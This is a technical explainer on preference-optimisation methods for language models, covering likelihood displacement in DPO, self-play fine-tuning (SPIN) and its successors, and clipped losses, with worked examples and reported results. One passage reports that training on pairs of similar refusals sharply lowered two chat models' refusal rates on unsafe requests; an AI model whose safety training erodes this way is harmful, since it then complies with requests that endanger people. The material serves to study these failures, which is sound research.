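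Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state, and training moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose a two-dimensional model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", where "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +4. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also changes the token vectors, which helps the preferred token, so the outcome depends on the relative size of the two effects.

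For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer, then:

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES formula has the same structure as the gradient condition, an inner product between the two answers minus the squared length of one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The probability of preferred answers fell more for models trained on higher-scoring groups and rose for those trained on the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the falls.

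Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers and marking refusals as preferred. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training often lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

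Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards probability on the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but raised the refusal rate less. The problem disappeared when the researchers used answers written by other models and labelled by people. That comparison changed both the source of the answers and how much they differed, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

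*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises another account of where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland's "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on whichever token is already most likely at each position. This could occur alongside the effect of token vectors. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which full-length answers will gain probability.

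### Underdetermination and a remedy

Similar gradients explain how a fall in probability happens, but the loss function must also allow it. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trace the problem to the loss function, which constrains the gap between two log-probabilities but not their level. They call this likelihood underdetermination.

They begin with an ideal version of DPO that compares all possible answers instead of a finite set of pairs. Its loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

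−β E[s(y) log π(y)] + ½ E[KL(½ ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))]

Here s(y) is the average probability that answer y beats another answer, minus one half. The first term raises the probability of answers that usually win and lowers that of answers that usually lose. The second term is a regulariser that keeps the model near the reference. It measures how far σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is from one half, so it is zero when the two answers have equal implicit rewards. It is zero for every possible pair only if the trained model equals the reference model.

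Ordinary DPO computes both the preference term and the regulariser only on labelled pairs. The regulariser then restricts only the gap between the rewards of the two answers in each pair, so both rewards can again rise or fall together. But the regulariser doesn't use the preference labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled answers. Guo and colleagues therefore apply it to every answer.

They prove that, at any optimum of this fuller loss, all unlabelled answers change by the same factor relative to the reference model. Preferred answers change by a larger factor and rejected answers by a smaller one. An invented prompt with one labelled pair shows the difference:

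| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Rejected answer | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| All other answers | 0.50 | 0.601 | 0.979 |

Both trained models make the preferred answer 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so their DPO losses are equal. Model B breaks the new rule because the preferred answer's probability fell to a tenth of its former value while the probabilities of the other answers nearly doubled. With a single pair, satisfying the rule requires the preferred answer to become more likely than under the reference model, because probabilities sum to one and the answer whose probability is multiplied by the largest factor must therefore gain.

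Computing the regulariser over every possible answer is infeasible, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) groups all unlabelled answers into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled answers. This adds almost no computation. PRO controls the total probability of the unlabelled answers but not how it is divided among them, so one bad answer could still gain probability at the expense of the others. PRO also needs suitable settings to have a finite optimum. Guo and colleagues report that PRO reduced the problem and performed about as well as DPO or better.

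### Does DPO still match reinforcement learning?

DPO's usual justification is that it has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two optima match only if the reinforcement learning optimum gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected answer in the same pair.

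That condition can fail. Let δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and Δr the true difference in reward. At the reinforcement learning optimum:

δ_opt = δ_ref + Δr/β

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38, so δ_ref is −4. With Δr = 0.2 and β = 0.1, δ_opt is −2. The optimal model still makes the rejected answer about seven times as likely as the preferred one, because the difference in reward is too small to justify moving further from the reference. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO would keep raising δ past −2. They found that 45.5 per cent of the pairs in one dataset violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1.

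The proof that the condition is necessary has a gap. It starts from the reinforcement learning optimum, raises δ slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. But this step assumes that every label on the pair marks the same answer as preferred, and under that assumption the loss also falls for pairs that meet the condition. If the data instead contains labels preferring each answer, in the proportions the Bradley-Terry model predicts, DPO has a finite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this optimum matches the reinforcement learning optimum without the condition on the reference model. The mismatch therefore arises because all the labels prefer the same answer, which is also why the margin is unbounded.

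The 45.5 per cent figure mostly reflects pairs in which the reference model gave the preferred answer a lower total probability than the rejected one. The average Δr/β was only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69. A preferred answer can have a lower total probability just because it is longer, since each extra token reduces the total.

Even so, DPO can lower its loss on a pair while the model still finds the rejected answer more likely. If δ_ref is −40 and β is 0.1, the margin has reached 4 by the time the two answers are equally likely, and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a poor starting point by first fine-tuning the reference model on rejected answers. DPO then reached length-controlled win rates of 15 to 17 per cent, against 24 to 28 per cent for their method, which requires a larger margin. With the ordinary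 reference model, the rates were much closer, at 25.1 per cent for DPO and 26.6 per cent for their method.

### Choosing a checkpoint in a tool-calling study

Developers can track the preferred answer's implicit reward directly if the margin is a poor measure of it. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) compared the two measures on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles simulated customer-service requests by calling software tools. To build 161 training pairs from the model's own actions, Tang matched successful and failed attempts at the same task, found where they diverged, and labeled the action from the successful attempt as preferred.

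Tang trained 16 DPO configurations with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps, then ran each on all 375 benchmark tasks. The paper gives details for three. "Accuracy" here is the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly:

| β | Steps | Reward of preferred answer | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355 |
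| 0.20 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe loss of ability on airline and retail tasks |

The configuration with the widest margin and highest accuracy was among the failures. Across all 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive reward on the preferred answer was the best guide to which model to keep. A negative reward means the model has become less likely to take an action that worked. Unlike the margin, the sign is also comparable across runs with different β.

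Tang's results support treating a negative reward as a warning, but they don't establish zero as a general threshold. Tang used one model and gave no error bars, and the training pairs came from the same tasks as the evaluation. The two failed runs in the table also trained for longer, one at a higher learning rate, so overtraining may have caused both the negative reward and the poor results. A reward of +0.03 is also very close to zero.

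### When a falling probability is harmless

In other settings, a negative reward on the preferred answer is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO, as the original recipe recommends. *From r to Q∗* (2024) shows why their probability should then fall. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward is:

E[β log(π/π_ref)] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

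The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative once the two models differ. If fine-tuning has made the preferred answers typical of the reference model, their average reward must fall too. In a test on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rewards of both answers declined after such fine-tuning. Without it, the rewards showed little overall trend, and the preferred answers' reward stayed above zero.

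A large fall in an answer's log-probability can also overstate how much the model's behaviour has changed. An answer with a log-probability of −50 would almost never appear word for word, even before training. If it is 200 tokens long, a drop to −58 lowers the probability of each token by only about 4 per cent on average. The model may still write answers with the same content in slightly different words.

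A fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless when the probability moves to answers that are at least as good. This is most plausible for summaries or general advice, where many answers are acceptable and the preferred one may be only the better of two mediocre attempts. In 2024 experiments on DPO-type methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved while this probability declined somewhat.

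It is riskier when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning, where most alternatives to a correct answer are wrong. The risk is similar for refusals of unsafe requests, calls to software tools, and pairs whose preferred answer is an expert demonstration that the model should learn to reproduce.

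Developers can keep the preferred answer's reward from falling by adding a term that rewards probability on that answer, as *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* does. But a steady reward on that answer doesn't measure the other answers the model might write, so judging quality requires sampling and evaluating new answers.

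## What happens when the standard answer is always preferred to the model's own?

Some training recipes replace the human labeller with a fixed rule that labels the standard answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. This makes preference data easy to collect, because any set of prompts with example answers can supply the preferred answers and the model writes the rejected ones. However, the labels stay the same even when the model's answers become as good as the standard ones.

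### History: SPIN, 2024

Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) is the best-known method of this kind. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* because, after ordinary fine-tuning on a set of example answers, a model commonly stops improving with more passes over the same examples. One extra pass lowered their model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 57.23, although its answers were still worse than the examples.

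SPIN works in rounds, which the papers call iterations and number from zero:

1. The current model, π_t, writes an answer y′ to each prompt.
2. Each pair combines y′, as the rejected answer, with the standard answer y to the same prompt.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, with π_t as the reference model.
4. The trained copy becomes π_{t+1}. It writes the rejected answers for the next iteration and serves as the new reference.

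Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, print the objective for one iteration as follows, with λ in place of β:

π_{t+1} = argmin E[ ℓ( β log [π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − β log [π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)] ) ]

E is the average over prompts, standard answers and the model's answers. The function ℓ can be any decreasing convex function, and the experiments use the logistic loss, ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). With this loss, each iteration is a run of DPO on pairs labelled by the rule. Because the reference model changes each iteration, all implicit rewards return to zero at the start. The reward margin at the end of iteration 3 therefore measures only what changed during that iteration.

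The name "self-play" comes from the derivation, which describes a game between two versions of the model. The main player is a scoring function f, meant to give standard answers high scores and the opponent's answers low ones. The opponent then changes to write higher-scoring answers, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from π_t. Its best response is proportional to π_t(y|x) · exp(f(x, y)/β), the same form as the optimum behind DPO. Chen and colleagues restrict f to β log(π/π_t), so the opponent's best response is π. One training run therefore produces both the scoring function and the next opponent.

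The SPIN experiments used Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, a dataset the model had already been trained on. From iteration 1 onwards, training also reused the previous iteration's pairs.

| | Before SPIN | Iteration 0 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six benchmarks | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
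| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |

For comparison, the same starting model scored 61.31 after ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. With longer training on the pairs from iteration 0, the score levelled off below that of iteration 1, so generating new answers helped.

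The average never declined, but Chen and colleagues also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for iterations 2 and 3 and raised β from 0.1 to 5.0 for iteration 3. The final gain may have been small because of these restraints as well as because the model was near its limit.

Chen and colleagues describe the preferred answers as human-annotated, but the answers come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. They are therefore teacher answers in the terms used above, and the experiment trains a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer a stronger model's answers to its own.

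One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the limits of SPIN. When asked how the economic growth of the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns, the teacher says that it has no access to current data and suggests local statistics. Before SPIN, the model referred to "given material" that did not exist. By iteration 2, it opened with the teacher's disclaimer but then cited a 2019 report and a growth forecast of 2.3 per cent a year.

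### The equilibrium and the closed form

Chen and colleagues prove that if π_t equals p_data, the distribution of standard answers, no other model has a lower SPIN loss. They also prove that if π_t differs from p_data, another model has a lower loss for some value of β. The natural stopping point is therefore a model that writes exactly like the standard answers, and they acknowledge that this caps its quality.

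These results don't show that repeated iterations reach the stopping point. That depends on where each iteration leads. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the optimum of the DPO loss for any source of pairs. If π_w is the distribution of preferred answers and π_l that of rejected ones, the optimal policy is:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

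The formula follows from the best margin for a pair with mixed labels, which is the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins. Take two possible answers, a and b. Pairs that prefer a to b occur in proportion to π_w(a)·π_l(b), and pairs that prefer b to a in proportion to π_w(b)·π_l(a). The best margin is therefore:

log [π_w(a)/π_l(a)] − log [π_w(b)/π_l(b)]

An implicit reward of log(π_w/π_l), plus any constant, gives the right margin for every pair of answers. Dividing this reward by β and taking the exponential gives the factor by which an answer's probability changes relative to the reference model.

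The derivation doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, but it does assume that the two answers in a pair are independent draws for the given prompt. Ordinary preference data breaks this assumption, because a labeller chooses the winner by comparing the two texts. SPIN satisfies it, since the standard answer doesn't depend on what the model happens to write. In SPIN, π_t is both the source of rejected answers and the reference, so the formula becomes:

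π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [p_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x)]^(1/β)

Chen and colleagues derive this version separately. At β = 1, π_t cancels and the model reaches p_data in a single iteration.

### A two-answer example

A prompt with only two possible answers shows what happens at other values of β. The following figures are a calculation from the formula, not results reported in the papers. Suppose that the standard answers use A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, while the model uses each half the time. After one exact optimisation, the odds of A are:

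odds of A = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1 the odds of using A are 1.5, so the model uses A 60 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate. At β = 0.1, the value used in most of the original experiment, the odds are about 58 and the model uses A 98 per cent of the time, so it correctly favours A but by far too much.

Repeating the process makes this clearer. Let e_t be the log-odds of A under the model minus the log-odds of A among the standard answers. Each exact iteration multiplies this error by the same factor:

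e_{t+1} = (1 − 1/β) · e_t

The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires β to be above 0.5.

| β | Error multiplied by | Start | After one iteration | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 50% | 52.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 50% | 69.2% | 50% | 69.2% |
| 0.1 | −9 | 50% | 98.3% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

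Chen and colleagues write that the process naturally converges to p_data. Under exact optimisation, it converges only when β is above 0.5. They also recommend raising β as the model approaches p_data, which the formula supports.

The same example contains a small case of reward inflation. At β = 0.1, the model matches the standard answers when the reward margin between A and B is 0.04, but the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41. About four-fifths of the fall in the loss comes after the model has passed the correct 60 per cent. During that stretch, the falling loss and growing margin look like progress, but the model is moving away from the answers it should imitate. This can happen even when the labels are correct and data is plentiful.

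Real training stops far short of the exact optimum. Iteration 0 in the original experiment had only about 1,600 updates, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Benchmark scores rose through iterations 0, 1 and 2 at β = 0.1, which would be very unlikely if each iteration multiplied the error by −9. SPIN's good results therefore depend on stopping early, which its equilibrium proof doesn't cover.

Stopping early works because each iteration starts in a sensible direction. Every margin is initially zero, so every pair has a weight of one half. The updates from the model's own answers cancel on average, because the expected gradient of a model's log-probability over its own samples is zero. This leaves β/2 times the ordinary fine-tuning gradient on the standard answers.

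Pan and colleagues prove that when DPO keeps generating new rejected answers as the model changes, its gradient for small β is close to that of fine-tuning on the preferred answers with a KL penalty. In their experiments, the two methods produced similar scores. SPIN keeps its rejected answers fixed within an iteration, so its resemblance to fine-tuning weakens as training continues. The average direction of SPIN's initial update cannot explain why it beat further fine-tuning, so the advantage must come from later updates, less noisy gradients, or differences in settings such as the learning rate.

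### Later runs that peak and decline

Two newer papers, *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that SPIN's scores can fall if it runs for longer. The first introduces a method called T-SPIN, and the second's method is also called SPACE. The papers share a lead author and several other researchers at Nanjing University and Alibaba, so they are not independent replications.

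Both papers use 50,000 UltraChat examples, five iterations and ten benchmarks, but the benchmarks differ, so averages are comparable only within a column. These are the results for SPIN:

| | Mistral-7B, Wang, Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Wang, Sun and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, Wang, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 48.42 | 42.51 | 38.56 |
| Iteration 0 | 48.51 | 42.60 | 40.07 |
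| Iteration 1 | 47.82 | 42.52 | 39.84 |
| Iteration 2 | 49.33 | 42.30 | 41.14 |
| Iteration 3 | 48.61 | 41.30 | 40.92 |
| Iteration 4 | 48.57 | 42.32 | 40.62 |

SPIN peaked at iteration 2 in two of the three runs and at iteration 0 in the third. After iteration 2, scores fell by only 0.76 points for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Zephyr-7B. GSM8K accounts for almost three-quarters of the Mistral-7B decline. The model's score on GSM8K jumped from 32.85 to 40.26 between iterations 1 and 2, then dropped to 34.87.

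The two papers also report different scores for SPIN on the same base model and benchmark. After iteration 1, Mistral-7B scored 32.85 on GSM8K in one paper and 39.67 in the other. That gap is larger than the later fall in score, so a single run isn't enough to tell exactly when SPIN peaks.

Zephyr-7B continued to learn some things from the standard answers while losing others, which its average score doesn't show. Between iterations 2 and 4, its score for following precise instructions rose from 14.46 to 22.88, while its MMLU score fell from 57.74 to 53.59 and its scores on two harder knowledge tests fell by two to three points.

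Differences in set-up may explain why the original experiment showed no decline. The experiments in the newer papers used only new pairs, whereas Chen and colleagues also kept the previous iteration's pairs. The Mistral runs also started from a model that had not been fine-tuned on example answers, although SPIN was designed to be used after such fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that the standard training configuration and the starting checkpoint changed after their experiments.

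In iteration 0 of SPIN on Mistral-7B, Wang, Chen and colleagues found a familiar problem in which the reward margin widened while the rewards of both answers fell.

Wang, Sun and colleagues compared rewards with log-probabilities on Zephyr-7B. In iteration 0, the standard answers had higher log-probabilities on average than the generated ones. In iteration 1, the standard answers had higher rewards than the generated ones but lower log-probabilities, and nearly half of the training examples showed this combination.

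The two measurements can conflict because the implicit reward measures only the change in an answer's probability. Wang, Sun and colleagues regard this as a flaw in SPIN, since a model generates text according to probability, not reward. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model's own samples are usually texts to which it gives a high probability, and total log-probabilities also depend on length. The finding does show that a positive margin is not evidence that the model would write the standard answer.

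### Does the objective become constant?

Both papers attribute the decline to the model's answers becoming more like the standard ones as it improves. Once the model's answer y′ equals the standard answer y, the two terms in SPIN's loss cancel. The loss is then log 2 for every possible model, so any model is optimal and training becomes unstable.

The algebra is correct for a pair of identical answers, but the loss on such a pair is constant, so its gradient is zero and training on it doesn't change the model. The argument explains why progress might stop, but not why scores would fall.

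Identical pairs are also rare when answers are long. Even a model that matched the standard answers perfectly would usually write a different text from the one in the dataset, because both texts would be independent draws from the same distribution. In that case, any two answers a and b are equally likely to appear with a preferred or with b preferred. If m is the reward margin between them, the average loss over the two orders is:

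½[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)] ≥ log 2

The two sides are equal only at m = 0. Moving m to either 2 or −2 raises the average from 0.69 to 1.13. The loss is therefore lowest when all answers have the same implicit reward, which means that the model has not changed, since probabilities sum to one. This convexity argument, from Chen and colleagues' proof, shows that the current policy is optimal, whereas the vanishing-gap argument implies that every policy is equally good.

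The result depends on the logistic loss being curved. With a linear loss, ℓ(m) = −m, the two orders cancel exactly and the average is constant. The average is also constant under the formula that *SPACE* gives for SPIN's objective, which subtracts one loss from another, ℓ(β log [π(y)/π_t(y)]) − ℓ(β log [π(y′)/π_t(y′)]). SPIN actually applies a single loss to the difference between the rewards, as *Triplets Better Than Pairs* correctly gives it.

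If the average loss keeps a good model in place, the explanation for the decline must involve the finite number of samples. In the two-answer example, suppose that the model already uses A 60 per cent of the time, as the standard answers do, and that training uses 100 pairs. About 48 pairs will contain one A and one B. An even split would have A preferred in 24 of them, but it would not be unusual for A to be preferred in 28 and B in 20. Exact optimisation on that sample multiplies the odds of A by (28/20)^(1/β), which raises the share of A from 60 to 68 per cent at β = 1 and to 98 per cent at β = 0.1.

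The problem is worse with real answers, because the same pair of texts almost never appears twice. As in other datasets with one label per pair, the margin then has no finite optimum. When the model is already close to the standard answers, the labels contain little information about quality, but the model can still lower its loss by memorising which texts came from the dataset.

The updates also don't fade as the model gets closer to the standard answers, because each iteration resets the implicit rewards to zero and every pair starts again with a weight of one half. The useful part of the gradient shrinks as the two distributions become more alike, but the random part does not. This fits the small, irregular declines in the table, although other causes, such as gradual loss of earlier knowledge, could also produce them. Running SPIN with several generated answers per prompt, or with β =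 1, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### SPACE: scoring each answer separately

SPACE keeps the rule that the standard answer wins but stops comparing the two answers with each other. It treats each answer as a separate classification problem, in which the model must tell whether the text is standard or generated. The approach comes from noise contrastive estimation, a statistical technique that learns a distribution by distinguishing its samples from artificial noise. Let r(y) = log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]. With one generated answer per standard answer, the loss is:

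L = −log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′))

With μ generated answers per standard answer, the general form is:

L = −log σ_μ(r(y)) − μ log σ_{1/μ}(−r(y′)), where σ_μ(z) = 1 / (1 + μ exp(−z))

The first term of SPACE's loss decreases only when the standard answer's reward rises, and the second only when the generated answer's reward falls. Adding the same amount to both rewards therefore changes the loss. This addresses a problem with DPO, whose loss stays the same under such a shift, so the probabilities of both answers can fall together. In iteration 0 on Mistral-7B, the standard answers' reward rose under SPACE but fell under SPIN.

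If the two answers are identical (y′ = y), the loss is −log σ(r) − log σ(−r), which rises from 1.39 at r = 0 to 2.25 at r = 2 or r = −2. Such a pair therefore discourages the model from moving away from r = 0, whereas under SPIN it has no effect. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum of their loss is p_data and that a model which has reached p_data stays there. Both proofs concern averages over the full distributions, so they don't rule out memorisation of a finite dataset.

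SPACE also differs from SPIN in having no coefficient on its rewards, which amounts to β = 1. In the two-answer example, its exact optimum is 60 per cent, the same as for SPIN at β = 1. Part of SPACE's stability could therefore come from the larger coefficient instead of the separate terms, and only a comparison with SPIN at β = 1 would distinguish the two explanations.

### T-SPIN: a third answer and no reference model

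T-SPIN adds a third answer to each pair. This answer, y₀, comes from the model as it was before the first iteration and stays the same throughout. The loss is:

L = ℓ(α log π(y|x) − α log π(y′|x)) + w · ℓ(α log π(y′|x) − α log π(y₀|x))

The coefficient α has the same role as β, and w is the weight on the new comparison. Wang, Sun and colleagues set α to 1 and w to 0.1, except in iteration 0, where y′ and y₀ come from the same model and w is 0. The second term rewards the model for preferring its recent answers to its original ones. These should still differ even when the recent answers resemble the standard ones.

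The loss also omits the reference model, because the KL penalty in the opponent's objective is replaced with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The reward is then α times the log-probability, so a higher reward always means a more likely answer. Across iterations 0 to 2, standard answers remained more likely on average than generated ones.

Removing the reference model has a theoretical drawback, as the two-answer example shows. Suppose the model began at 50 per cent A and has reached the correct 60 per cent. In the comparison between standard and recent answers, A and B are now preferred equally often, which favours equal log-probabilities and therefore a 50 per cent share for each. The comparison with the original answers slightly favours A. With the researchers' settings, the exact optimum is 50.9 per cent A, so full optimisation would move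 the model away from the standard answers. SPIN prevents this by using the reference model to measure changes from the current policy. T-SPIN's good results, like SPIN's at small β, must depend on stopping training well before the optimum.

### Results on Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B

Both new methods improved steadily in the experiments. Figures can be compared only within a column or with the matching column of the SPIN table.

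| | SPACE, Mistral-7B | T-SPIN, Mistral-7B | T-SPIN, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.42 | 42.51 | 38.56 |
| Iteration 0 | 50.18 | 42.71 | 39.75 |
| Iteration 1 | 51.48 | 43.32 | 42.56 |
| Iteration 2 | 51.83 | 43.56 | 42.79 |
| Iteration 3 | 52.03 | 44.90 | 43.23 |
| Iteration 4 | 52.43 | 45.02 | 43.47 |

T-SPIN's final scores were 2.7 to 3.9 points above SPIN's. That gap is much larger than SPIN's decline from its peak, so most of the benefit comes from learning more, not just from avoiding the decline. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 200,000 UltraChat examples also finished behind T-SPIN, scoring 44.17 with Mistral-7B and 42.01 with Zephyr-7B.

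On Zephyr-7B, T-SPIN's gains were concentrated in two of the ten benchmarks. The instruction-following score rose from 2.76 to 31.08 and the GSM8K score from 25.85 to 40.67, which together account for almost nine-tenths of the increase in the average. The instruction-following test checks requirements such as a minimum word count, and the starting score of 2.76 left much room for improvement.

An ablation of T-SPIN provides the best evidence on the vanishing-gap argument. Wang, Sun and colleagues removed the comparison with the model's original answers (y₀), leaving only the gap between standard and recent answers. Zephyr-7B's average benchmark score went from 39.75 to 39.45, then to 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79. Scores on individual benchmarks were erratic, but the average levelled off without collapsing. A disappearing signal would produce such a plateau, and the comparison with the original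 answers evidently helped the model keep improving.

The same ablation finished about a point above SPIN, which ended at 40.62. Removing the reference model or changing the coefficient may therefore have helped even without the third answer. In another test, adding the reference model back to the full T-SPIN loss lowered the average in every iteration.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also tested a self-play version of IPO, which penalises margins above a target. Mistral-7B's average score stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's through all five iterations. Limiting the margin kept the scores stable in this case but did not improve the answers. Another option is to change the weights during training, as the self-play method TPAW does.

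### DRIFT: masking the shared text

Even when two answers are not identical, they may share much of their text. *DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, AAAI 2026) removes this shared text from the comparison. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both answers in the same order, possibly with gaps, and applies SPIN's loss to the remaining tokens.

Suppose the standard summary is "The meeting moved to Friday at noon" and the model writes "The meeting is on Friday at ten". Both contain "The meeting" and "Friday at", so the loss compares the words that differ: "moved to" and "noon" in the standard summary, and "is on" and "ten" in the model's.

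Masking affects only the shared words after the first disagreement, such as "Friday at", which are the words gradient entanglement can make less likely. Masking earlier words makes no difference because their contributions to the margin already cancel.

DRIFT adds a second loss for vocabulary. For each distinct token in the standard answer, it takes the highest probability that the model gives that token at any position in its own answer, and penalises low values. The model can therefore get credit for giving a token high probability in the wrong position.

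Liao and colleagues compared DRIFT with SPIN on summarisation, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the standard one, and averaged the scores over five datasets. They number their iterations from one.

| | Fine-tuned model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
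| SPIN | 44.00 | 46.03 | 46.14 | 46.11 | 44.86 |
| DRIFT | 44.00 | 47.29 | 48.35 | 48.60 | 48.74 |

SPIN levelled off for three iterations and then lost more than half of its gain. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B showed similar falls. Since this result comes from a different research group, model and task, the late decline is less likely to be specific to one set-up.

Masking appears to contribute to DRIFT's lead. Without it, the first-iteration score fell from 47.29 to 46.49; without the vocabulary loss, it fell to 46.99. These tests cover only the first iteration, before SPIN declined, so they don't show whether masking prevents that decline. The vocabulary loss also gives DRIFT an advantage on ROUGE-1, because it trains the model to use words from the standard answer. A higher score may mean a better summary or just a closer match in wording, and human ratings would help to distinguish the two.

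## How does clipping inside the preference loss work?

A clipped preference loss stops falling once some quantity passes a fixed bound. SLiC, a loss used in the 2024 overoptimisation experiments, clips the reward margin at 1. Like DPO's loss, it can still fall while both answers become less likely. Another option is to clip the reward of each answer separately.

### The dual-clip loss

Chen, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *TSO*, proposed such a loss at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. TSO is a method for repeated rounds of preference training, which also mixes answers from several models. The researchers had noticed that the rejected answers dominated training under DPO. Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and γ⁺ and γ⁻ two positive constants. The dual-clip loss for one pair is:

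L = max(0, γ⁺ − r⁺) + max(0, γ⁻ + r⁻)

The first term shrinks as the preferred answer's reward rises and reaches zero at γ⁺. The second shrinks as the rejected answer's reward falls and reaches zero at −γ⁻. The reference model doesn't change during the run, so the gradient of each reward is β times the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

| Term | Gradient before the bound | Gradient after the bound |
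|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −β ∇log π(y⁺) | 0 |
| Rejected answer | +β ∇log π(y⁻) | 0 |

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term makes the preferred answer more likely and the second term makes the rejected answer less likely. Until it reaches its bound, the first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer, scaled by β.

DPO's gradient has the same two parts, but they share a weight:

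−β · σ(r⁻ − r⁺) · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

Suppose the rejected answer's reward has dropped to −6 while the preferred answer's is still 0. The shared weight then falls from 0.5 to about 0.0025, so DPO almost stops training the model toward the preferred answer, even though the model is no more likely to write it than before. Under the dual-clip loss, each answer's term keeps its full weight until that answer's reward reaches its own bound.

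This separation is incomplete at first. While both terms are active, their sum is γ⁺ + γ⁻ − (r⁺ − r⁻), which depends on the rewards only through their margin, so the update has the same direction as DPO's. Gradient entanglement can still make the preferred answer less likely.

The situation changes when the rejected answer reaches its bound. Take the earlier invented pair with ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. In units of the step size, the updates have these effects:

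| Active terms | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | −4 |
| Preferred only | +4 | +5 |

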